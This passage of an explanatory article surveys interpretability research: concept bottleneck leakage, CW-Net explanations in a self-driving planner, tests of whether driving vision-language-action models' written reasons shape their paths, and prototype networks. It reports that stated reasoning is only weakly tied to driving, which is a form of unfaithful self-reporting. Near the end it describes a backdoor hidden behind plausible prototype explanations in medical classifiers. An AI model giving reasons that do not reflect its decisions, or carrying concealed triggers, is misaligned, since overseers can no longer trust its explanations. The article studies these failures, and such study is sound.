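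Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show how this arises in a task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if either concept is present. When they trained f and g separately and rounded the scores to 0 or 1, the first concept's scores followed the concept, apart from some uncertain cases. When they trained f and g jointly with a small λ, those scores followed the label more closely than the concept. The loss rewards this because the answers improve and the concept still counts as correct if its score is on the right side of 0.5.

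Concept accuracy can't detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-drawn shapes, and both got nearly all the concepts and labels right. They then replaced every concept score with its true value. Since nearly all the scores were already on the right side of 0.5, this mostly just rounded them to 0 or 1. One model's label accuracy was unharmed, but the other's fell 67 points below that of a label predictor trained on true concepts.

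They also propose a direct measure, which compares how much a predicted score ĉᵢ reveals about the label with how much the true concept cᵢ does:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. On CUB-200 this measure correlated at 0.72 with the harm leakage caused in simulations of people's corrections, but on skin lesions the correlation was only 0.49.

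*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the leakage measure to four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which passes f a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single score, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic variant scored 0.108. A fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its low score doesn't show that the concepts determine the answer.

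Concept embedding models are more accurate than ordinary ones, and *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the extra accuracy comes from information in the embeddings, which people don't see. The model it audited identified 67.5% of the birds. A simple classifier trained only on the concept scores the model displays identified 52.2%, while a classifier trained on the embeddings identified 68.6%.

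### Roman law and random letters

If a model decides through its named concepts, replacing them with meaningless or irrelevant ones should make it much less accurate. Tapli and colleagues tried random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and then words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. Concept models of the kind used in the label-free design still scored above 85% on ImageNet100.

The concept layer multiplies the backbone's features, z, by a matrix A to get concept scores, and the last layer multiplies those scores by a matrix B to get class scores. The result, B(Az), equals (BA)z, so the two layers together act as a single matrix, BA. With enough concept units, training can choose B so that BA does whatever an ordinary last layer would have done, regardless of what the units are named. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) found that 64 random concepts were enough for 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which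 has ten classes.

This is a serious problem for explanations from such models. The model would have been about as accurate with gibberish in place of sensible concepts, so a list of those concepts next to a correct answer doesn't show why the model chose it, even if it looks like a reason.

### Attempts at a cure

Tapli and colleagues added a step that sets negative values to zero while the model computes its concept scores, so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. Using senseless concepts then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, to roughly 60%, where guessing would give 1%. The names therefore matter more than before, but a lot of information still gets through when the concepts are senseless. The added step also lowered accuracy with sensible concepts, from 87.96% to 82.27%. Training the model to imitate a black box's outputs raised it to 85.56%, although the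 researchers acknowledge that someone still needs to check models trained this way for leakage.

*Concept Flow Models* arranges concepts in a tree, with separate concepts at each fork, which limits how much information random concepts can carry. With 64 random concepts, it scored 75% on CIFAR-10 instead of 90%.

A stricter fix is to train f and g independently and round every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. This removes small differences, such as the one between 0.90 and 0.97, so by Parisini and colleagues' definition there can be no leakage. But g can still recognise the species first and then fill in that species' usual attributes. In Saralajew and colleagues' audit, an ordinary concept model was trained on the species-level labels that most studies use, and a classifier working from its scores identified 69.0% of the birds before rounding and 68.5% after.

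Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replace the scores with prose. A multimodal language model describes the image in several captions, a filter deletes class names and related terms, and a text classifier predicts the label from the remaining text. They describe the design as free of leakage because the classifier receives no image features. An advantage is that people can read everything the classifier receives. However, the captioning model could recognise a bird and describe what such birds usually look like rather than what the image shows. The text classifier is also a black box, and Cagliyan and colleagues use post-hoc methods to find which phrases influenced its predictions.

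### Is some leakage worth having?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. A list of concepts is almost never complete. A model restricted to a list that lacks "scales" can't reliably recognise reptiles, and users will not accept a model that is much less accurate.

In one test, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the CUB-200 concepts. A model trained independently on them reached 47.6% accuracy. A second model reached 73.3% with 500 additional units that had no assigned meaning but were available to the final classifier. It was penalized during training for wrong answers given after all the named concepts had been set to their true values. With that penalty, a person's corrections to the concepts continued to help, which they often fail to do in models with extra units.

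The two models also used the named concepts similarly. They shared, on average, 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for a given species, about as many as two copies of the stricter model trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is good evidence that leakage need not make corrections useless, which was one of the main complaints against it, but it is a weaker defence of the explanations. About 26 points of accuracy came from units that nobody can interpret, so for many birds the named concepts can't be the full reason for the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial and replies that a model without leakage would explain no more and be far less accurate. That seems right for someone who wants help identifying birds, but someone investigating a wrong diagnosis would need to know whether the named concepts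 or the other units produced it. Because f is a weighted sum in this model, engineers could at least add up the contribution from each group separately and show both totals with each answer.

### From pixels to concept

Even without leakage, people can only interpret the model from the concept scores onwards. The function g, which computes those scores, is an ordinary deep network, and people can't tell from a score of 0.9 for "red shoulder patch" what in the image produced it. The model may have detected red on the shoulder, or it may have recognised the species from the bird's head.

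Saralajew and colleagues found strong signs that concept models predict attributes the photograph doesn't show. They gave several classifiers the attributes that a human annotator had recorded for each photograph, and the best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds. Published accuracies for concept models are usually above 70%. The annotations are noisy because only one paid worker labeled each image, and a network may detect differences that yes-or-no attributes leave out, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit. But the gap is large, and species-level labels, which give every photograph of a species the same attributes, help to explain it. These labels disagree with the annotator in 18% of cases, often because the photograph doesn't show the part in question. A model can score far above 82% on them only by predicting attributes that aren't visible, and the usual models score about 95%.

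The researchers then blurred the body part that each concept refers to. In a concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and in those cases a user would have seen a different species explained by almost the same concept scores.

One remedy is to stop g from using the whole image. Saralajew and colleagues built a version in which each concept score depends on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so anyone can check which patch produced it. A classifier using only these scores identified 43% of the birds, compared with 72% when the backbone could use the whole image. The 43% figure is close to what the human annotations support, which suggests that much of the usual accuracy comes from context outside the patch.

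Yet the patches were often the wrong ones. With species-level labels, the highest score fell near the head 80% of the time for concepts about the head, but near the body only 18% of the time for concepts about the body. The model was using the head to predict the colour of wings and tails. Training on labels for individual photographs raised the figure for the body to 46%, but tails stayed at 8% and legs at 4%.

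## How far have explanations come in real self-driving cars?

Researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional have put a concept bottleneck into the planning software of a real car. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) shows the person behind the wheel how strongly the planner registers concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described the method, and *Nature* published the final paper on 2 September 2026.

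CW-Net explains only the car's planner. A separate perception module processes the sensor data and gives the planner a description of the scene, including the other road users, the map and the route. An opaque network therefore does the hardest part of the perception task before the planner starts work.

### How the planner scores a path

The original planner is a black box that works in four steps.

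1. A trajectory generator proposes a set of candidate paths.
2. A scene encoder turns the description of the scene into a list of numbers.
3. A second encoder combines that list with each candidate path i, which gives a feature vector zᵢ for each path.
4. A reward layer R turns each zᵢ into one score, and the car follows the path with the highest score.

The researchers trained it on 80 hours of expert human driving, so paths score higher the more they resemble what a human driver would do.

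CW-Net changes only the last step. It replaces the reward layer with a concept classifier C, which turns zᵢ into a probability for each concept, and a new reward layer R′, which turns those probabilities into a score:

score of path i = R′(C(zᵢ))

The researchers froze everything in the first three steps. They trained C on labels for types of driving scene, using 130 million examples according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They trained R′ to prefer the paths that the original planner had chosen, so it also learned to copy the planner's mistakes.

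Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful" because R′ receives only the concept probabilities. Nothing about the scene can affect a path's score without passing through them. This is a real advantage over an attention map, which later layers may override, but it doesn't guarantee that a person looking at the screen will identify the right reason. Suppose R′ is a simple weighted sum, the car has two candidate paths, and the concepts have these invented weights and probabilities:

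| Concept | Weight | Keep going | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | +1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Close to another vehicle | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

"Keep going" scores 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15 and "stop" scores 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25, so the car stops. The screen shows the probabilities for the chosen path, which are 70% for "close to another vehicle" and 60% for "approaching stopped vehicle". "Close to another vehicle" lowered both scores by the same amount, so it didn't affect the choice, but a driver reading the screen would probably think it was why the car stopped. To see the actual reason, the driver would also need the probabilities for the rejected path.

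### Good driving, poor concepts

Adding the concepts hardly changed how the planner drove. In simulations on nuPlan, a benchmark for motion planners, CW-Net and the original planner differed by less than 1% on every driving measure. The original was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, but a little weak at starting from a standstill. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, by CW-Net co-author Tomov (2026), describes the original planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". The result therefore shows only that CW-Net did not make this planner worse, not that it matches the best planners available.

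The concept classifier did much worse. In the 2024 preprint, its accuracy on held-out data averaged 54%, with 77% recall and 23% precision. It detected most scenes with a given label, but on average fewer than one in four of its detections were correct. MIT News describes the final system's explanations as accurate, but The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the supplement to the *Nature* paper still shows errors in recognising concepts.

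One would expect the planner's driving to suffer if it chose paths purely by concepts that it recognised this badly, yet its driving did not suffer. One possible reason is that most driving is easy and the candidate paths are often much alike. Another is leakage, since training rewarded the probabilities for reproducing the original planner's choices. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1, or training the classifier on meaningless labels, would help to show which explanation is right.

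### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Researchers tested CW-Net in a Motional car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver. In three situations, the driver was at first wrong about what the car was doing.

In the first, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, that concept's probability fell and the car set off. This supports the explanation, although moving the car may have changed other inputs too. A more serious problem is that the researchers used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the planner's own scoring, so the concepts did not determine the car's path. The explanation was therefore post-hoc, and the argument for causal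 faithfulness doesn't apply to it.

In the second, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, though no vehicle was ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place and the probability rose almost as it had before. By their measure, the distance between the recordings with and without the cone was 1.12 for the concept and 1.6 for speed, compared with an average of more than 200 between random events.

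This explanation accurately reflected what the planner had registered, even though it was wrong about the road. That makes it useful to an engineer looking for the fault, who needs to know what the planner registered. But the experiment only ruled out the cone as the cause. It did not identify what in the scene had raised the probability of a stopped vehicle, and Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain this. CW-Net can show that the planner treats a scene like the training scenes with that label, but the encoders that make the scenes alike are as opaque as before.

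The Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), an earlier method from the same line of work, gave people something more concrete to look at. It predicts a trained agent's action by comparing the current situation with specific stored examples. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that PW-Net relies on people to pick these examples, which is expensive and hard to scale, and that a version that learned its own examples performed noticeably worse than the black box. Their method automatically picks one real example per action and matched PW-Net on standard simulated control tasks. CW-Net avoids having to choose examples by using general types of scene, so it has no particular scene to show. Kenny and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

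The third case is the most worrying. The car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. The planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a rule-based backup system had stopped the car each time.

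The driver was right to be careful, but the screen offered weaker evidence than the story suggests. A low reading could mean either that the planner had missed the cyclist or that the concept classifier was bad at recognising cyclists. The preprint raises the possibility that the training data contained too few cyclists. The low reading made someone suspicious of a car that seemed to be driving well, but it took an investigation of the software to settle the question.

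The researchers left out a fourth case because the trajectory generator had failed. CW-Net is little help with that kind of fault, since it can only score the paths the generator proposes. If every proposed path is bad, the concepts may explain why one scored higher than another, but not why the generator produced no good one.

### From one driver to many

Results from one safety driver can't show that the explanations help people in general, so the 2024 preprint added an online study with 120 participants. The study recreated the three situations, giving one group CW-Net's explanations and a control group generic ones. Participants rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first guess. Agreement averaged 3.37 in the CW-Net group and 5.46 in the control group, a large difference. But telling participants that the planner had registered a nearby vehicle in effect gave them an alternative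 to the driver's guess. The study shows that they accepted this alternative, which is easier than predicting what a car will do next.

The *Nature* paper, which The Rundown summarises, reports tests of how well people could predict the car's behaviour. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another analysed 99 participants and compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. Explanations improved people's predictions, including for surprising events. The larger study used recordings from public roads, but a person was driving the car at the time. Nobody has shown that the system, CW-Net, prevents crashes. The Rundown also reports that the project's website calls it a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

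### Driving models that give reasons in words

Vision-language-action models can explain their driving in sentences, which are easier to understand than a row of percentages. They take in camera images and text, and output both language and a path for the car. LINGO-2, which the British company Wayve introduced in 2024, generated a commentary on its driving as it drove on public roads. Tomov argues that CW-Net has an advantage over such systems because explanations in natural language may be easy to understand but inaccurate.

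NVIDIA's Alpamayo shows why this worry is reasonable. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a vision-language model first processes images from several cameras, the car's recent movements and a text prompt. It then generates a short "chain of causation", which links a driving decision, such as slowing down, to its causes, such as a speed bump. A second network, the action expert, refines random noise in steps into values for acceleration and curvature, which a final calculation converts into a path.

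*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) assumes that the path correctly reflects the written reasoning. The design allows this but doesn't enforce it. At every layer, the action expert can draw on the vision-language model's stored features for the images and the car's movements as well as for the text, so it could plan a sensible path without using the written reasoning at all. In CW-Net's main design, by contrast, all the information used for planning must pass through the concepts. People can read Alpamayo's stated reason and its final path, but not the calculation that is supposed to connect them.

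Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested that connection directly in four models, including two versions of Alpamayo, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They kept the images unchanged, edited the reasoning the model had generated, and had the model plan a path from the edited text. In one example, they changed a reason to move left around a truck on the right into a reason to move right around a truck on the left. In others, they negated the decision, substituted a decision from another scene, or deleted the text.

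Any edit might disturb the path slightly, even one that doesn't affect the meaning, so they also made a paraphrase of each text and subtracted its effect:

effect of meaning = change in path after the edit − change in path after the paraphrase

Across the models and on both benchmarks, changing the sentence's meaning moved the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, so a small effect isn't the same as none. A small effect can also be reasonable, because a good planner should rely on the images if the sentence places a truck on the left and the images show it on the right. That would justify the driving, but it would still mean that the sentence did not determine the path.

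The researchers then ran the reverse experiment. They erased the object cited in a model's stated reason from the video, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They tested 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for the earlier Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for a model called AutoVLA. If a model's stated reasons are faithful, removing an object that mattered should change both the reason and the path. From both sets of experiments, Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving.

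An earlier test supports the same conclusion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained models with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's motion and navigation lowered them a lot. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and not a cause of the plan. Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether a particular model uses the text it generates, so they edited the text instead.

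*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify causes. In one example, a car drives through a green light past a pedestrian waiting at a crossing and a parked car. The car proceeds because the light is green, the pedestrian would matter only if they stepped out, and the parked car doesn't matter. On 7,285 questions about distinctions like these, the best of 13 models was right 70.6% of the time and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered better did not plan better when the researchers asked how the car should drive if the scene were different.

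Some of those answers depend on judgement. An AI model drafted the causal diagrams behind the questions, and human reviewers edited 46% of them. But a few bad labels probably don't explain why the answers and paths were unrelated. Because they were unrelated, a convincing account of the traffic is not evidence that the plan is well founded.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), which tried to correct Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning as the model generated it. A monitor called TRUST estimated whether the reasoning was going wrong and, if so, steered it towards a better continuation. In one scene, the original reasoning treated a van in the next lane as if it were blocking the car's lane, while the corrected reasoning dealt with the bend ahead. Steering raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. All three measures of path accuracy also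 improved in tests where the car's actions affected what it encountered next, most of all where the original model struggled.

So the reasoning stage can affect the driving. This is compatible with the earlier results if the action expert responds more to text that agrees with the images than to text that contradicts them. The improvement may also come from the features that accompany the corrected sentence rather than from its wording, since the action expert uses them. Either way, engineers have a reason to correct the text, but a passenger still can't assume that a given sentence explains a given manoeuvre.

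It may be possible to train models so that the path they choose depends on the reasoning they write. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training on about 100,000 driving scenarios with a reward that gives equal weight to an accurate path, reasoning in the required format, and faithfulness. A separate model called Pinocchio estimates the faithfulness, and Google's Gemini helps to evaluate it after training. But training could produce text that Pinocchio rates as faithful even though the path doesn't depend on it. Editing the text after training, as Manalu and colleagues did, would test that dependence better than another model's rating.

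### Modular systems and the limits of transparency

In *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, Bellone, Sell and Soe (2025) argue that verbal explanations from a black-box language model describe a situation without helping anyone debug the system, and can be badly misleading. They would rather divide the driving into modules for perception, planning and control that engineers can inspect separately.

DeepDriving (2015), an early system, used a convolutional network to estimate 13 quantities from each image, such as the car's angle to the road and its distance from the vehicles ahead. A simple hand-written controller then used these estimates to drive in a racing game. The design resembles a concept bottleneck, but its intermediate quantities are physical measurements. Its appeal is that anyone can check an estimate, such as that the next car is 30 metres away, and see from the controller's formulas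 how it affects the speed. However, the network that produces the estimates is still opaque.

Several later planners, such as ChauffeurNet and PlanT 2.0, also start from a readable description of the scene. Because these planners are neural networks, people can read their inputs but can't easily follow how the planners use them, a problem that CW-Net partly solves.

*FROST-Drive* (2026) notes that errors in traditional modular pipelines can compound from one module to the next and that engineers must tune many components by hand. Most end-to-end systems now still have separate parts (a vision encoder, a planner and a decoder that outputs the path), but the encoder passes on features rather than a list of named objects. If engineers add a display of detected cars to such a system, the planner may still use information that the display leaves out.

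Bellone and colleagues conclude that a fully transparent driving system is "likely impractical", particularly in complex real-world traffic. They acknowledge that classical controllers can keep a car at a chosen speed and on a chosen path with equations that engineers fully understand, and that robots have steered around test tracks since the 1980s. But they argue that nobody has equations for what other road users will do. Solving detailed equations of motion for an entire route would also take too much computation, and it would assume that nothing along the route changes. They add that black-box networks work best for perception and can sometimes outperform people, for example in low light.

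They recommend a hybrid, with readable rules for decisions such as changing lanes and black boxes for detecting objects. They also think simple rule-based systems could be enough for shuttles or delivery vehicles in restricted areas. The paper reports no experiments, and its case rests on what current methods can do, so it doesn't establish that full transparency is impossible. Full transparency remains their long-term goal. But the driving systems described here are consistent with their view, since each leaves perception to an opaque network.

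The cyclist case shows a benefit and a limit of hybrids. The investigators could trace the fault because the car had separate modules. The perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for one. They could have found this mismatch without a concept layer. But if the perception module had missed the cyclist, the list of objects and the probabilities on the driver's screen would have looked the same as for an empty road.

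## Can a network justify its answer by comparison with examples?

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the Prototypical Part Network, or ProtoPNet, which classifies photographs by comparing them with stored patches called prototypes. Birdwatchers often explain an identification in roughly the same way, by comparing part of a bird with a picture in a field guide. Rudin, who helped design ProtoPNet, uses it as her example of a readable vision model.

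ProtoPNet needs less labelling than a concept bottleneck because it learns from photographs labelled with species names, and nobody has to list or label concepts. It also gives more information than an attention map because it shows what a highlighted region resembles as well as where it is.

### From a photograph to a score

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps.

1. A convolutional backbone turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.
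2. The network compares each cell with each prototype, which is a list of the same length. It squares the differences between matching numbers and adds them up to get a squared distance, d².
3. It converts each squared distance into a similarity score and keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype.
4. For each species, it multiplies these scores by weights and adds up the results. The species with the highest total is the answer.

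The formula in step 3 is:

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The small positive number ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. Suppose ε is 0.0001 and the prototype is the head of a red-bellied woodpecker. A cell that matches it closely, with d² = 0.01, scores log(1.01 / 0.0101) = 4.61. A cell that matches it poorly, with d² = 4, scores log(5 / 4.0001) = 0.22. The network keeps the higher score, so if the prototype's weight for "red-bellied woodpecker" is 1, that species gains 4.61 points. If the bird's head were out of the picture and no cell came closer than d² = 4, the prototype would add only 0.22. In an example from the paper, a woodpecker's head scored 6.499 and its wing 4.392.

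Training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. Each species has ten prototypes, and the training loss is lower when an image has a patch close to one of its own species' prototypes and no patch close to those of other species. At this point a prototype is a list of numbers that doesn't yet correspond to any picture.

The second stage, projection, ties each prototype to a real photograph. The training program searches all the training photographs of the prototype's species for the cell nearest to the prototype, then overwrites the prototype with that cell's numbers. The network can then display the part of the photograph that each prototype came from. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it can't change an answer that was correct by a wide enough margin. The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes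 those between a prototype and other species towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "it doesn't look like a sparrow, so it may be a woodpecker".

On CUB-200 photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet's accuracy with six different backbones ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the ordinary network with the same backbone. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but also tripled the number of prototypes people have to examine.

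People can read the similarity scores, the weights and the sum, but not the backbone that determines how similar two patches are. The pictures also don't show which features make two patches match. Two wings might match because of their colour, a stripe or the texture of the feathers.

### Fewer prototypes and more pictures

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and many of these 2,000 prototypes are near-duplicates. Several successors reduced the number. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes so that species can share them, and ProtoPool learns during training which species should share which prototypes. ProtoTree arranges a smaller set in a decision tree, so the answer comes from a series of comparisons instead of one long sum.

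PIP-Net changed more of the design. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) describes how PIP-Net's prototypes compete for each patch, which pushes the network to assign each patch to a single prototype. Training also encourages the network to assign the same prototypes to two altered versions of an image. The final-layer weights can't be negative, so no prototype can count as evidence against a class. PIP-Net has no projection stage and instead illustrates each prototype with the ten training patches that activate it most.

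Showing several patches makes it easier to work out what they have in common. If all the patches are the same shade of blue, for example, the prototype probably stands for that colour. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, modified ProtoPNet-style networks to show several patches and reported comparable accuracy. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) instead explained ProtoPNet's prototypes with a separate method after training. That may be useful, but ProtoPNet was supposed not to need post-hoc explanation.

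### Patches that look alike only to the network

A comparison explains a network's answer only if the things the network scores as similar also look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that they may not.

The researchers first tried to make a ProtoPNet match prototypes to the wrong place by adding noise to bird photographs. The noise was too faint to see, changing no pixel value by more than about 3% of its range. In one example, the network had correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. After the change, it matched the prototype even more strongly to the bird's stomach, and it still named the right species. The researchers tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 test images. They moved at least one match in 99.5% of the images with one backbone and 93.0% with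 another.

The second experiment is more worrying for ordinary use, because nobody meets such carefully designed noise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on a dataset in which the photographs of 100 of the 200 species were heavily JPEG-compressed, as could easily happen if the images came from different sources. The networks were right 80% to 82% of the time on test photographs compressed in the same way. On the original photographs, which look almost the same to a person, they were right only 45% to 50% of the time, and the similarity scores of the best-matching prototypes dropped sharply. The networks had learned to use traces of the compression, but their explanations showed one bird part next to another, with no sign of the compression.

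Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately altered images cut the success rate of the first attack to 34% and 27%, but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Compressing half of all training images at random greatly reduced the second problem, and accuracy on original photographs was 76% to 78%. However, a team would have to suspect compression before it used this remedy, and the explanations would give it no reason to. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They are most concerned about medical images, where people are less likely than with birds to notice that a comparison makes no sense.

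The highlighted patch may also be the wrong region. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. But each cell in the map can depend on a much larger area than the box covers, as in Kim and Canny's driving network, so pixels outside the box may have produced the match. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) note in *Birds look like cars* that other researchers have measured this misalignment and tested the faithfulness of the patches that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree display. They also note that the similarity map is more faithful than the box, which can greatly simplify it.

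### Car headlights and hidden triggers

Baniecki and Biecek then tested how much the prototypes' pictures matter to a network's accuracy. They trained ProtoViT, a 2024 prototype network built on transformers, to recognise the birds in CUB-200, replaced each prototype with the nearest patch from a set of car photographs, and retuned the final layer. Accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best of three backbones, but from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. The altered network would identify a seabird called the least auklet mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

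The headlight explanation is faithful, because similarity to the headlight contributes to the total, but it doesn't help anyone judge the answer. The final layer needs reference points whose distances differ from one species to another, and those points don't have to come from birds. Concept models that kept most of their accuracy with words from an article on Roman law had much the same weakness.

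Baniecki and Biecek also used patches from 13 bird species that are not in CUB-200, and accuracy was between 79.7% and 85.6%. Users might notice a headlight, but few would spot this substitution from small pictures of feathers. The experiment shows that neither high accuracy nor a plausible picture is good evidence that the original bird prototypes are good reasons, though it doesn't prove that they are bad ones.

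Their other attack was a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's output whenever the input contains a certain trigger. They used PIP-Nets that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. The trigger was a small mark in a corner of the image. They trained each network to reverse its answer when the mark was present while keeping its prototype explanation close to the original. In a second version, they let the explanation change to support the false answer.

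The attacks worked on about 85% of images with a trigger. The most successful attack changed 97.3% of the answers, while accuracy on normal skin images stayed at 87.6%. Since PIP-Net computes its answer from the prototype scores, those scores must change when the answer does. But the change can appear as one new prototype on a plausible patch of skin, far from the trigger. Looking through all the prototypes in advance wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because the training patches that illustrate them contain no triggers.

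An attacker would need control over the training, which would also be enough to plant a backdoor in an ordinary network. The result matters because the prototype network usually didn't expose the tampering, as people might expect a readable model to do. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They suggest concept bottlenecks for secure uses, since a person can compare a named concept with the image. However, they knew of no tests of backdoors in concept bottlenecks, and an attacker could use leakage to hide one.

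### Removing bad prototypes

Some researchers accept that networks will learn bad prototypes and try to make them easier to fix. YoursProtoP, a method by Michalski and colleagues, splits prototypes that mix two features, such as a bird's throat and its head. A user sorts some of the prototype's patches into two groups. The program copies the prototype, trains one copy on each group while the rest of the network stays fixed, and then retunes the two copies' final weights. Michalski and colleagues report that this makes the concepts more consistent without reducing accuracy.

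Other prototypes should be removed, such as one that responds to a ruler beside a skin lesion. But deleting a prototype can reduce accuracy, and retraining the network may take days and still not solve the problem. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) avoid retraining by computing many good versions of the network in advance. They call their method Proto-RSet, after the Rashomon sets of almost equally good models in Rudin's argument.

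Finding every good version of a whole vision network would be impossible, so Proto-RSet keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and varies only the final weights. It first finds the weights with the lowest error, then approximates how the error grows as the weights change from those values, using a formula that contains only squares and products of the changes. With this approximation, all the weight settings below a chosen error limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each weight.

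Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which corresponds to slicing the ellipsoid with a plane. Any point on the slice is a network that fits the training data well without the prototype. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, the program can immediately report that the network needs that prototype. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different, so the edited network reached its answers in a different way.

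Donnelly and colleagues tested 18 combinations of dataset and backbone. Given a well-tuned ProtoPNet, Proto-RSet took less than 20 minutes to compute, and it maintained its test accuracy when they removed up to 100 prototypes at random. A simpler method, which deletes the prototypes and refits the remaining weights, also maintained its accuracy. Proto-RSet's advantage is therefore that users can explore the alternatives themselves and find out immediately when a request is impossible.

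For their user study, the researchers deliberately biased a bird classifier, and participants used Proto-RSet to correct it. The researchers also used the method to simplify a skin cancer model. These demonstrations are useful, but people can only remove a bias they can recognise in a prototype's picture. The JPEG traces in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, for example, would have gone unnoticed. And because the backbone doesn't change, information about the bias may still affect the answer through another prototype.

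### DisParQ describes an image by its parts

Baniecki and Biecek complain that research on prototypes has stagnated on images of birds and cars and needs networks trained on ImageNet. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, October 2026) works at that scale. It starts from DINOv2, a large backbone pretrained on unlabelled images, and leaves it unchanged. It then trains a system on top of DINOv2 that describes each image as a small set of parts. This takes five steps.

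1. DINOv2 produces features for each region of the image. Two small added networks combine features from several of its layers and enlarge the result to a grid of 32 by 32 locations.
2. The system compares each location with 1,024 prototypes, each of which stands for a part concept such as a wheel or a beak. It selects the 16 that match the image best overall.
3. It assigns each location to exactly one of those 16, which divides the image into regions that don't overlap.
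4. For each region, it calculates how the average features differ from the prototype and stores the difference as a short code, called an attribute. The prototype might stand for wheels in general, and the attribute for what this wheel looks like.
5. A decoder, which is a small transformer, receives only the parts, their locations and their attributes. From these it reconstructs DINOv2's overall summary of the image, and an ordinary classifier uses the reconstruction to choose the answer.

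Training needs no class labels, part labels or text. It mainly rewards the decoder for matching DINOv2's summary, so a good match means the description has kept most of the summary's information.

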